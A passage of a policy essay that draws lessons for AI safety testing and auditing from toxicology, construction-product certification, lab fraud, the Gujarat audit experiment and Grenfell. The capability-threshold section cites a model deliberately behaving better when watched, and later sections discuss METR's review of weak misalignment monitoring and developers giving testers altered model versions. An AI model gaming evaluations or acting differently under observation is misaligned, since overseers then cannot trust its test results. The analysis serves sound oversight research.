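Worse, the method rewards weak studies. A study of ten animals, like a test of ten prompts, can easily miss a harm that occurs one time in ten, while a study of 50 would miss it only about 0.5% of the time, so a company that uses fewer animals is more likely to get a high "safe" dose. Many toxicologists therefore prefer the benchmark dose. They fit a curve to the results at all doses, find the dose that would increase harm by a fixed amount, such as 10%, and use the lower end of the uncertainty range around that dose. A small study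 gives a wider range and so usually a stricter limit. AI regulators should also make weaker evidence lead to stricter limits, because a badly run capability test makes a model look safer.

### What AI would need to use these methods

Both calculations require knowing how much results vary and how harm changes with load or dose. They also require a product that stays the same. AI testers can measure variation fairly easily because they can run a model thousands of times. But variation between runs doesn't measure the difference between a test and real use, just as testing ten concrete cylinders made in one careful laboratory doesn't show how strong the concrete will be when builders mix it carelessly.

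For AI, we mostly don't know how test scores relate to harm. Putting less load on a column makes it less likely to break, but a model that scores half as much on a virology test isn't necessarily half as dangerous. It might be almost useless to a terrorist until it can solve the one problem that defeats most amateurs, and its score might hardly change when it learns to. Dividing the score by a hundred, as regulators do with chemical doses, would therefore be meaningless. A margin is easier to set for hacking, because testers can relate practice attacks to real ones.

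Users can extend what a model can do even after it is frozen, so a safety margin for AI has to allow for changes after the test. Engineers and toxicologists seldom have to allow for later changes on this scale.

### Limits on risk

A regulator could avoid having to interpret scores by setting a limit on the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how other industries do this. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For a nuclear plant in Britain, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

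Such limits have clear advantages for AI. They concern the harm the public cares about, and a regulator can use the same unit for hacking and biological weapons. A company that has to state the limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The developer can still choose how to reduce the risk, which matters when safety methods change every year.

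The obstacle is estimating the risk. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills thousands. Analysts think that 20 people a year would seriously try to use the model for this, and that safeguards would stop 90% of them from getting help. If *u* is the increase in each remaining person's chance of success, then

20 × 0.1 × *u* = 1/10,000

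and *u* can be at most 1 in 20,000. No trial could measure an increase that small. By the rule of three, showing even a success rate below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 volunteers without a success. The estimate of 20 people is also little better than a guess. If the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the permitted increase could be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000.

Koessler and colleagues recognise this weakness, and they warn that a strict risk limit would also encourage companies to produce low estimates. They recommend that a regulator or company first set a risk limit, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to that much harm, and use the result to help set a limit on those abilities. The company would then base its decisions mainly on the model's abilities. This approach seems right for now. Even a rough calculation like the one above is useful, because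 it shows which guesses matter most and lets anyone dispute them. Koessler and colleagues also say that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to define the acceptable level of risk, which, like the limits on unequal treatment, is a political choice.

### Limits on capability

The same group noted in 2024 that developers setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if few people want to misuse the ability or society has good defences against such misuse.

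A more common complaint is vagueness. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reviews criticisms of the first company frameworks and cites OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with biological and other weapons, which two reasonable observers could interpret differently. Under OpenAI's somewhat more precise revision of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This wording specifies who gets the help and what to compare it with, but not how much help is "meaningful". A number alone doesn't remove the vagueness either, as Anthropic's two answers about doubling the pace of AI progress showed.

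These thresholds are unfinished by the standards of the concrete industry, because they are as vague as a rule that concrete must be "meaningfully strong". A usable threshold for biology might require that, in a trial of a stated size, volunteers with the model complete a particular difficult step no more than five percentage points more often than volunteers with only the internet. People could disagree about the five-point limit, but they would have a specific figure to debate.

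Pistillo proposes adding earlier warnings based on "precursory capabilities", the skills a model must have before a more dangerous one is possible. For example, a model can't deliberately behave better when watched unless it can tell, at least some of the time, that someone is watching. A developer that tested for the simpler skill would have a margin measured in steps, which avoids the problem of dividing scores. The margin disappears if a new model gains several skills at once, or if it reaches the dangerous ability by a route nobody thought of. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a list of these skills, and the Frontier Model Forum to start the work. JTC 21 took so long over its first standard that the industry's draft would probably be the one in use for years.

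### A margin for weak elicitation

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, because people with more time may bring out abilities that the testers missed. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the test and safeguards that work less well than expected, but the Code doesn't specify its size.

Testers could estimate part of the safety margin by recording how results improve with effort. Suppose a team gets a model to complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks after one week of work on prompts and tools, 16% after two weeks, 19% after four and 20% after eight. The curve is flattening, so a modest margin may be enough. If the figures were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the team could not tell where the model's limit lies, and a pass would mean little. A second team that starts afresh provides a further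 check, since the first may have missed a whole approach.

The regulator could then make the pass mark stricter where the testing was weaker, as the benchmark dose does. A developer that gave testers a week and no fine-tuning access would have to stay further below the danger line than one that gave them two months and full access. Concrete producers face a similar choice. Under BSI's 2000 edition, an established plant with certified production control needed one sample per 400 cubic metres, and a plant without it needed one per 150.

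### A margin for time

Developers also need a margin for progress between tests. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time "effective compute" had risen sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. The company planned to set the thresholds for its warning tests low enough to leave a buffer until the next round of testing.

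There is now a figure for progress at the frontier that makes such a buffer easier to calculate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Over a gap of six months the frontier would therefore rise by a factor of

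2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

Suppose a regulator wants strong protections in place before any model can do 40 hours of skilled software work, and tests the leading models every six months. The warning level should be 40/3.2, or about 12.5 hours. METR found that public models already reach up to 27 hours, so they would already have passed the warning level, and at the same rate the frontier would reach 40 hours in about two months. With monthly tests, the factor would be only 1.2 and the warning level could be 33 hours. A developer that finds the six-month margin too strict could reasonably ask for more frequent tests instead.

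The factor of 3.2 comes from METR's trend, which follows the best models as new ones replace old ones, so it doesn't forecast how a single model will improve. A model that nobody retrains won't become three times as capable by the summer, though better tools or prompts may improve it by an amount that testers have to measure separately. A new release may also gain much more or less than the average. The trend is based on software tasks, so it doesn't show how fast models are improving at biology. Even for software, a horizon based on succeeding half the time can understate what an attacker can do with ten tries when only one has to succeed.

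The trend is most useful for rules that cover successive models, or for safeguards that must withstand attackers who use the newest models. A filter tested in June may face much better automated attacks in December even if its developer has changed nothing. The margin also depends on the trend continuing. If the doubling time fell to two months, six months would bring an eightfold rise, and the 40-hour limit would need a warning level of 5 hours instead of 12.5.

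## Choosing who tests and who pays

A regulator that sets a warning level of 12.5 hours must also decide who measures the model. A developer whose first test gives 13 hours has an obvious reason to test again and, if the second result is 12, report that instead. An outside tester has less reason to do this, unless the developer chose the tester and can choose a different one next year. EU law on construction products addresses this problem in unusual detail because it has to cover products ranging from kitchen sinks to the steel in bridges.

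### Six levels of outside control

Regulation (EU) 2024/3110 sets out six "assessment and verification systems". The manufacturer runs factory production control in all six, but the systems differ in how much a notified body also does. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1310*, published in August 2026, assigns products to these systems.

| System | What the outside body does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
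| 4 | Nothing | Sinks, blinds and awnings |
| 3 | Tests samples that the manufacturer has picked | Thermal insulation, most properties of windows |
| 3+ | Checks the data and calculations behind environmental figures | The environmental figures for any product |
| 2+ | Inspects the factory and its production control, at the start and then periodically, while the manufacturer tests the product | Structural precast concrete |
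| 1 | Does the same inspections, and also picks the samples and assesses the product | Fire alarms, expansion joints for bridges |
| 1+ | Does all of that, and also tests further samples before the product goes on sale | Most properties of cement, reinforcing steel |

When choosing a system, the Commission considers what the product is for, how much damage a faulty one could do, how easily production can go wrong, and whether anyone would notice. Some faults are visible, such as a crack in a sink, but a builder can't see that a bag of cement is too weak.

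Some of the finer distinctions would suit AI. Bricks and blocks come under system 2+ if the building's design has low safety factors and under system 4 if it has high ones, so supervision is lighter when the safety margin is larger. A regulator could likewise supervise developers more lightly if their models stay far below a danger threshold. But a model's margin is measured by the same tests that need supervising, while an engineer can calculate a wall's margin from the drawings.

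Supervision also depends on what the manufacturer claims. If a production step, such as adding a flame retardant, improves how a product behaves in a fire, most products claimed to be in the top three fire classes come under system 1. Those claimed as class D or E come under system 3, and those in class F, which indicates almost no fire performance, come under system 4. Likewise, a developer that says its filter stops 99% of attacks should have to let an outsider attack the filter, especially if the filter is the reason for thinking the model safe to release.

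One product can come under several assessment systems at once. For example, an outside body fully controls the assessment of a window's fire performance but only tests samples for most of its other properties. Similarly, an AI regulator could require outside testing of a model's ability to help make biological weapons and leave the developer to test how well the model translates.

Under system 3, an independent laboratory does the testing, but the manufacturer can send it the best samples. An AI developer can do the same by giving testers a different version of the model from the one it later releases.

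### Why the AI Act treats biometrics differently

The EU's AI Act has only two conformity assessment routes for high-risk AI systems that are not part of another regulated product. In one, internal control, the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and design against the Act, much as a sink maker checks its own product under system 4.

Under the other route, a notified body approves the provider's quality management system, audits it periodically and examines the AI system's documentation. The notified body can see the training and test data, demand more tests and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may ask for access to the trained model only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient.

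Most systems on the Act's high-risk list go through internal control, including software that scores job applicants or ranks emergency patients. The patient-ranking software would probably still need a notified body if EU law also treated it as a medical device. The exception is biometrics, which covers remote face recognition and software that infers people's emotions or sorts them by sensitive traits such as ethnicity. Providers of these systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the system is for the police or immigration authorities, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

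The Act's recitals justify self-assessment for other uses, at least in an initial phase, on the grounds that certifiers have limited experience with AI outside product safety. They don't explicitly say why biometrics is different, but they warn that errors in remote identification can lead to discrimination by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. It probably helps that testers know how to measure these errors, so a notified body would have something definite to check. The requirement doesn't cover passport gates, because the list excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are.

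The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to the rest of the list. Delays to the harmonised standards have made the exception stricter than legislators may have intended. If the missing standards aren't available before December 2027, every provider of remote face recognition will need a notified body.

General-purpose models have no notified-body route. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under the Code of Practice, developers of models with systemic risk should also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a new model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed.

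### How a fraudulent laboratory changed chemical testing

Chemical and drug companies have long paid outside laboratories to test their products. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the largest in the United States in the 1970s. In 1976 FDA investigators began to discover that it had invented results. In one animal room, which staff called "the Swamp", a faulty watering system soaked the cages, and many animals died and decomposed before anyone could examine them, but the laboratory's reports looked complete. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the laboratory's main health studies of pesticides and judged about three-quarters of them invalid. A jury convicted three former employees of fraud in 1983.

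The laboratory was nominally independent of the companies whose products it tested. That did not help, because regulators mostly relied on its reports and rarely looked at the notebooks behind them.

The FDA responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, and the OECD agreed an international version in 1981. The rules govern how a laboratory works, not which test it chooses. One named study director is responsible for each study. Staff write the plan before they start, keep the original records, and sign and date every correction. A quality assurance unit that takes no part in the study checks the work. Government inspectors visit the laboratory and trace some finished studies from the report back to the raw data.

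This let countries trust one another's laboratories. Under the OECD's system of mutual acceptance of data, participating countries must accept one another's test data for their own assessments if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice. A company can therefore test a pesticide once instead of repeating the same animal study for each government. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. Each country still decides for itself whether the pesticide is safe enough to sell.

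AI testers could adopt most of these rules now, since they don't require a validated test. A developer would register its plan before an evaluation and keep complete logs, including those of abandoned runs. An inspector could then find the 13-hour result that the developer left out. Developers would also benefit from mutual acceptance, since they will not want to open their models to ten governments in turn.

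However, good records don't make a poor test informative. A well-documented Ames test still misses carcinogens that don't cause mutations. Some academic toxicologists complain that regulators give industry studies too much weight for following Good Laboratory Practice, even when a university study used a more sensitive method.

After the reforms, companies still choose and pay the laboratories, and regulators count on inspections to make fraud too risky.

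### An industry code without outside checks

The chemical industry took a different approach to its factories. In 1989 its American trade association created Responsible Care, a code that all members had to adopt. The public had lost confidence in the industry during the 1980s, particularly after the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In American polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so even a careful company suffered for the failures of others.

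King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examines Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. The code set no limits on pollution, and companies chose their own targets. A member could in principle meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the trade association, but nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code.

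It was reasonable to think the code might work. Executives might be embarrassed to report slow progress to their peers, good companies could teach others their methods, and the code might gradually change what managers considered normal. But a company with a poor record could also join to improve its image and change nothing, and outsiders would not be able to tell it from the other members.

The second prediction was closer to the truth. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that members had reduced pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. The comparison covered about 1,500 companies and allowed for plant size and the products they made. Companies that joined may have differed in other ways from those that didn't, so the result doesn't prove that the code slowed anyone down, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that peer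 pressure was enough.

In 2005, the association began requiring members to obtain third-party certification of their management systems, at headquarters and at their facilities. Quality Digest reports that members also had to publish figures on their performance.

The available studies suggest that certification didn't help. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on the performance of participating plants compared with others in the industry. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, however, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement.

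The most likely explanation is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a management system, not how much it polluted. AI faces a similar risk because management-system standards such as EN 18286 have arrived before standards for testing the AI systems themselves. Another possible explanation is that the certifiers had little to gain from being strict because the companies hired them.

### The Gujarat experiment

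The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had needed a yearly outside audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and sent the regulator a report.

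The rules included strong safeguards. Auditors needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certificate with the regulator every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

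The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plant had to accept the one it got.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
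- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at plants under the old system and found that auditors had been underreporting pollution. The legal limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

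The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

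About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old one, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to rule out chance. The estimate also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

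The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had imposed such penalties by cutting off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

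The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus may have helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, at the start of the second year. The changes also support one another. Without random assignment, an auditor who expects a repeat measurement might still want a reputation for leniency to win more clients. A plant could also secretly pay its assigned auditor for a better report if nobody repeated the measurements.

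Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015. Factories now pay for their audits again, but software assigns the auditor and the price is fixed, so who controls the money seems to matter more than where it comes from. 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study, reports that the scheme also includes rechecks by academic auditors. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

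### Governments or private auditors

Gujarat kept private auditors and changed their incentives. Other industries use government inspectors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, to see which work public bodies do themselves. It divides an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices such as phones, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body mostly checks the auditors.

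Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step method for deciding who should audit AI. The first step is to ask how critical the audit is. An audit is critical if the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, if checking the developer's claims is expensive, or if the auditor will see information that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The second is to ask who has the staff, skills and access for the work, or could acquire them. The third is to choose the auditor whose strengths suit the audit. They would accept an auditor chosen by the developer only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised, which rules out most tests for dangerous capabilities at present.

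For AI, this means that public bodies, or experts they appoint, would test for the most serious dangers, especially where testers need to see inside the model or use it without its usual safeguards. Private auditors under public supervision would check a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks that need only the model's answers.

The method is sensible, but it rests on what governments already do, and Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether the regimes work. Some of their measurements are also crude. For example, they estimate how uncertain an industry's risks are partly from the number of pages of ISO standards that cover it. It would be reasonable to use their list of questions without putting much weight on the rankings.

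*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger private role, in which auditors from companies and nonprofits would examine a developer as a whole. They would look at how the developer uses unreleased models internally, how well it protects them from theft and how it makes safety decisions, all of which tests of a released model can miss. The auditors would see confidential material and publish their conclusions. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions change.

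Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much an audit can establish. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. The second requires more confidential information and covers more of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, in the near term, the second for those closest to the state of the art. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

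These levels resemble the construction systems, which specify what the outside body must do, such as take its own samples. But an assurance level also indicates how far a reader should trust the result, which is useful for an investor or a hospital that sees only a one-page summary. However, a company could advertise an audit at the first level as proof of safety.

Several of the paper's many authors have real expertise but work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and might gain business from more audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. The paper takes seriously the danger that auditors won't be independent. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on other ways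 to pay auditors.

Their model for supervising auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Duflo and colleagues point out that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that this did not become law. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. An AI version would have the safeguards that Gujarat had before its experiment, plus better inspections.

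### Capacity, secrecy and capture

Random assignment worked in Gujarat because there were plenty of auditors. In the first year 42 audit firms took part, and more firms wanted the new contracts than the researchers could use. Only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI models. A developer could soon learn the habits of all of them, and one developer might provide a large part of an auditor's income. Choosing the auditor by lottery would still be better than letting the developer choose, but it would help less than it did in Gujarat.

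Governments face the same shortage. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for AI auditing. Adjusted for the size of the industry in 2024, it would need 600 to 900 people to match the staffing of American aviation regulation and 100 to 200 to match that of medical device regulation. They call the figures rough, and an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. The body would also have to hire people whom developers can pay far more. Fees from developers could cover higher salaries but would make the public body depend on them too.

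The small number of developers makes repeat checks affordable, but it also means a larger share of audits needs to be rechecked. Suppose an auditor falsifies every report and the regulator rechecks each one with a probability of one in five. An auditor with 15 reports a year has a 3.5% chance of avoiding a recheck (0.8^15), while an auditor with three has a 51% chance. An AI regulator should therefore have a second team repeat part of every audit, rather than recheck a few audits chosen at random.

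Secrecy is harder to deal with. An auditor who can see how a model's safeguards work could leak a way around them, and results on biological weapons can't simply be published. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, while boards and some regulators receive the full report. Security clearances would also help. But the less the public sees, the more it has to trust the auditor. Repeat checks by a second team with the same access are probably the best substitute for publication.

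The last worry is capture, meaning that testers come to serve the company or a political interest rather than the public. An auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company, even if the company isn't paying. Outside bodies can also be careless, as certifiers' failures before the Grenfell Tower fire in London showed. A government may not welcome a finding that delays a release if it wants its country's developers to win the AI race or depends on their models for defence. That is a reason to give private auditors and academics some access even where a public body does the main tests.

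### Where American arrangements stand

American arrangements for advanced AI mostly resemble the lower systems for construction products, though some give outsiders deeper access. The oldest date from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models for testing before and after release. A public body does the testing, as Stein and colleagues recommend for critical risks. But the agreements are voluntary and set no pass mark, so the government can warn a developer but cannot refuse it a certificate. It also has to keep the developers willing to cooperate.

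Illinois's frontier AI law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its value will depend on what the auditors examine. If they mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the audits will be closest to system 2+, in which the outside body inspects the factory and the manufacturer tests the product. They could then prove as disappointing as certification under Responsible Care. If auditors also rerun some of the developer's tests, the audits will be closer to the colleges' repeat measurements in Gujarat.

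The federal government has chosen a faster and looser route. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment follows from a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

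The hiring is a bigger problem than the order of the dates. Companies that choose their own auditors and negotiate the fee are in the same position as factories under Gujarat's old system. The government could fix much of this without a new law by asking the six to pay a set fee into a common fund, then using the fund to pay auditors it appoints from an approved list. Some companies might object that they know best who understands their technology. The government could let companies reject an auditor for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but not choose one.

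An outside reviewer can be critical even without such protections. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

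METR has traditionally relied on donations rather than on fees from the developers it evaluates, which may make it easier to be so blunt. It still needs their cooperation to see confidential material, and it cannot stop a release. In construction terms, METR examined the manufacturer's file and some of its production control, but did not decide whether to issue a certificate.

METR had access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

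## Detecting products and models tuned to the test

METR could see the weakness in Anthropic's monitoring because it read examples that the public could not. The companies that made the cladding and insulation on Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, did not give their certifiers a similar chance to see their products' weaknesses. On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a fourth-floor fridge spread quickly up the outside of the tower through cladding from a recent refurbishment. BBC News' *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* summarises the findings of the public inquiry that followed.

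The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) explains how the main products all passed, or appeared to pass, a fire test.

### What the fire tests measured

| Test | What burns | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| BS 476, parts 6 and 7 | A small sample | How readily the surface feeds and spreads a fire; a good result earned the label "Class 0" |
| EN 13823, the "single burning item" test | The product as fixed in use, next to a gas burner | Heat and smoke, averaged over at least three samples and used to give the product a class |
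| BS 8414, with pass criteria known as BR 135 | A full-size section of wall | That exact combination of cladding, insulation and fire barriers |

The small tests are cheap, but they can make a panel with a plastic core behind a metal face look safer than it is. The façade test is much closer to a real fire. A wall fails it if sensors high on the rig get too hot too soon, or if flames come over the top.

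For buildings over 18 metres, the two main options under English guidance were insulation that barely burns or a wall design that had passed the façade test. Plastic foam burns, so its manufacturers needed a wall design containing it to pass the test. Many people in the industry also took Class 0 to mean that a product was suitable for tall buildings.

### How three manufacturers got their passes

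Arconic made the cladding panels, which had 3 mm of polyethylene between two thin aluminium sheets. Builders either rivet such panels flat to a frame or fold them into "cassettes" that hang on rails, the form used on Grenfell Tower. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both versions. The riveted one achieved class B, though an Arconic manager later wrote that the company had done this by "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing more than 400 kilowatts of heat. Arconic dismissed this as a rogue result and told customers that the panel was class B however they fixed it. By 2011 its own further tests had shown that the result was not a one-off, but it told no British customer, laboratory or certifier about the failed test before the fire.

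Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, altered the wall it tested. Its first façade test, in February 2014, failed after 26 minutes. For the second, in May, it used thicker cladding and added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at the height of the upper sensors and at the top of the rig, with thinner cladding over them to keep the surface even. The wall passed, and Celotex sold the insulation as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18 metres in height" without disclosing the boards. It had been selective on a smaller matter since at least 2009, measuring its foam's insulating performance several times a day and declaring only the best reading.

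Kingspan, a competitor, tested a different product from the one it sold. After its K15 foam failed in January 2014, it switched to trial versions with a different chemical recipe and facing, and in July a wall containing one of them passed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry heard evidence that an employee had made sure the "trial" labels were removed from the boards. Kingspan used the result to sell ordinary K15 until October 2020. Fox and O'Reilly report in *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?* that the company has long said K15 was only 5% of the tower's insulation and that builders used it without its knowledge. The Inquiry accepts that little K15 was used on the building, but found that Kingspan's marketing had created the market that Celotex then entered by dishonest means.

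The fraudulent chemical laboratory invented readings, but these companies deceived with instruments that worked. They did it by choosing which results to release, what to put on the test rig and which version of the product to send. An AI developer could do any of these things even if the evaluation itself were sound.

### How the checks on them failed

The Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran the façade tests. The technician in charge of Celotex's second test denied knowing about the extra boards, but the Inquiry concluded that he knew. BRE's draft report left them out of its description of the wall, though one of its photographs showed them. BRE did better with Kingspan in March 2014, when it refused to pass a wall despite a formal complaint and talk of lawyers. The Inquiry thinks that BRE had gradually grown too close to its customers and put its finances before scientific rigour.

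The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certifier, made the more basic mistake of agreeing to certify Arconic's panel as it left the factory, although it had to be cut or folded before it could go on a building. Arconic sent only the test result for the riveted version. The BBA treated this as covering both versions, even though the laboratory's report limited the classification to riveted panels. The BBA also let manufacturers negotiate the wording of their certificates.

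A second certifier, Local Authority Building Control, supports council building inspectors. From 2009 it certified that K15 "can be considered a material of limited combustibility". This claim was false, and the tests cited in the certificate could not have supported it. When it learned of doubts in 2014, it kept extending the certificate while it waited for evidence. Meanwhile, one of its managers was preparing a quotation for certifying up to 30 more Kingspan products.

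The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was supposed to catch bad certifiers. Its policy was to review each of the BBA's schemes at least once every four years, but it assessed the cladding scheme only once between 2008 and 2016. It tended to check whether the BBA had followed the steps in its contracts, and Arconic's contract described one step only as "behaviour under fire". After the disaster, UKAS sent a lead assessor who had worked for the BBA until 2012. The team failed to notice that the fire data covered only riveted panels.

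There were several layers of oversight, but most checked paperwork from the layer below. Adding layers would do little for AI either, unless someone asks which tests are missing from the file.

### What Britain has changed

The government also commissioned an independent review of product testing, which it published in 2023. In the *Introduction and executive summary*, Morrell and Day found that Britain had no full list of companies that make or import construction products and no comprehensive database of products that had fallen short of their claims. The European alert system held only 113 entries for the sector over 13 years, and Britain had supplied three of them. Almost three-quarters of all the entries concerned smoke or carbon monoxide detectors. The numbers are probably low because so little checking was done. Judith Hackitt, who had led an earlier review of building safety, adds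 in the foreword that up to two-thirds of construction products were not regulated.

England's most effective reform may be the one that relies least on testing, a ban since December 2018 on combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres. For those buildings, a manufacturer of plastic foam gains nothing from rigging a façade test. Official guidance also dropped the Class 0 fire rating in March 2025, and UKAS has changed its contracts so that confidentiality no longer stops it from disclosing fraud or danger.

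The Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would certify products and require manufacturers to give it each product's full testing history. In February 2025 the government accepted the idea of a single regulator but not that it should certify products, saying this would create a conflict of interest. It also proposed a general safety duty for products that no standard covers. In January 2026 the Building Safety Regulator separated from the Health and Safety Executive as a step towards the single regulator.

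A product's testing history matters more than who certifies it. A regulator that had seen the results of the 2004 cassette test would have had good reason to keep Arconic's panels off tall buildings.

### A car that recognised the laboratory

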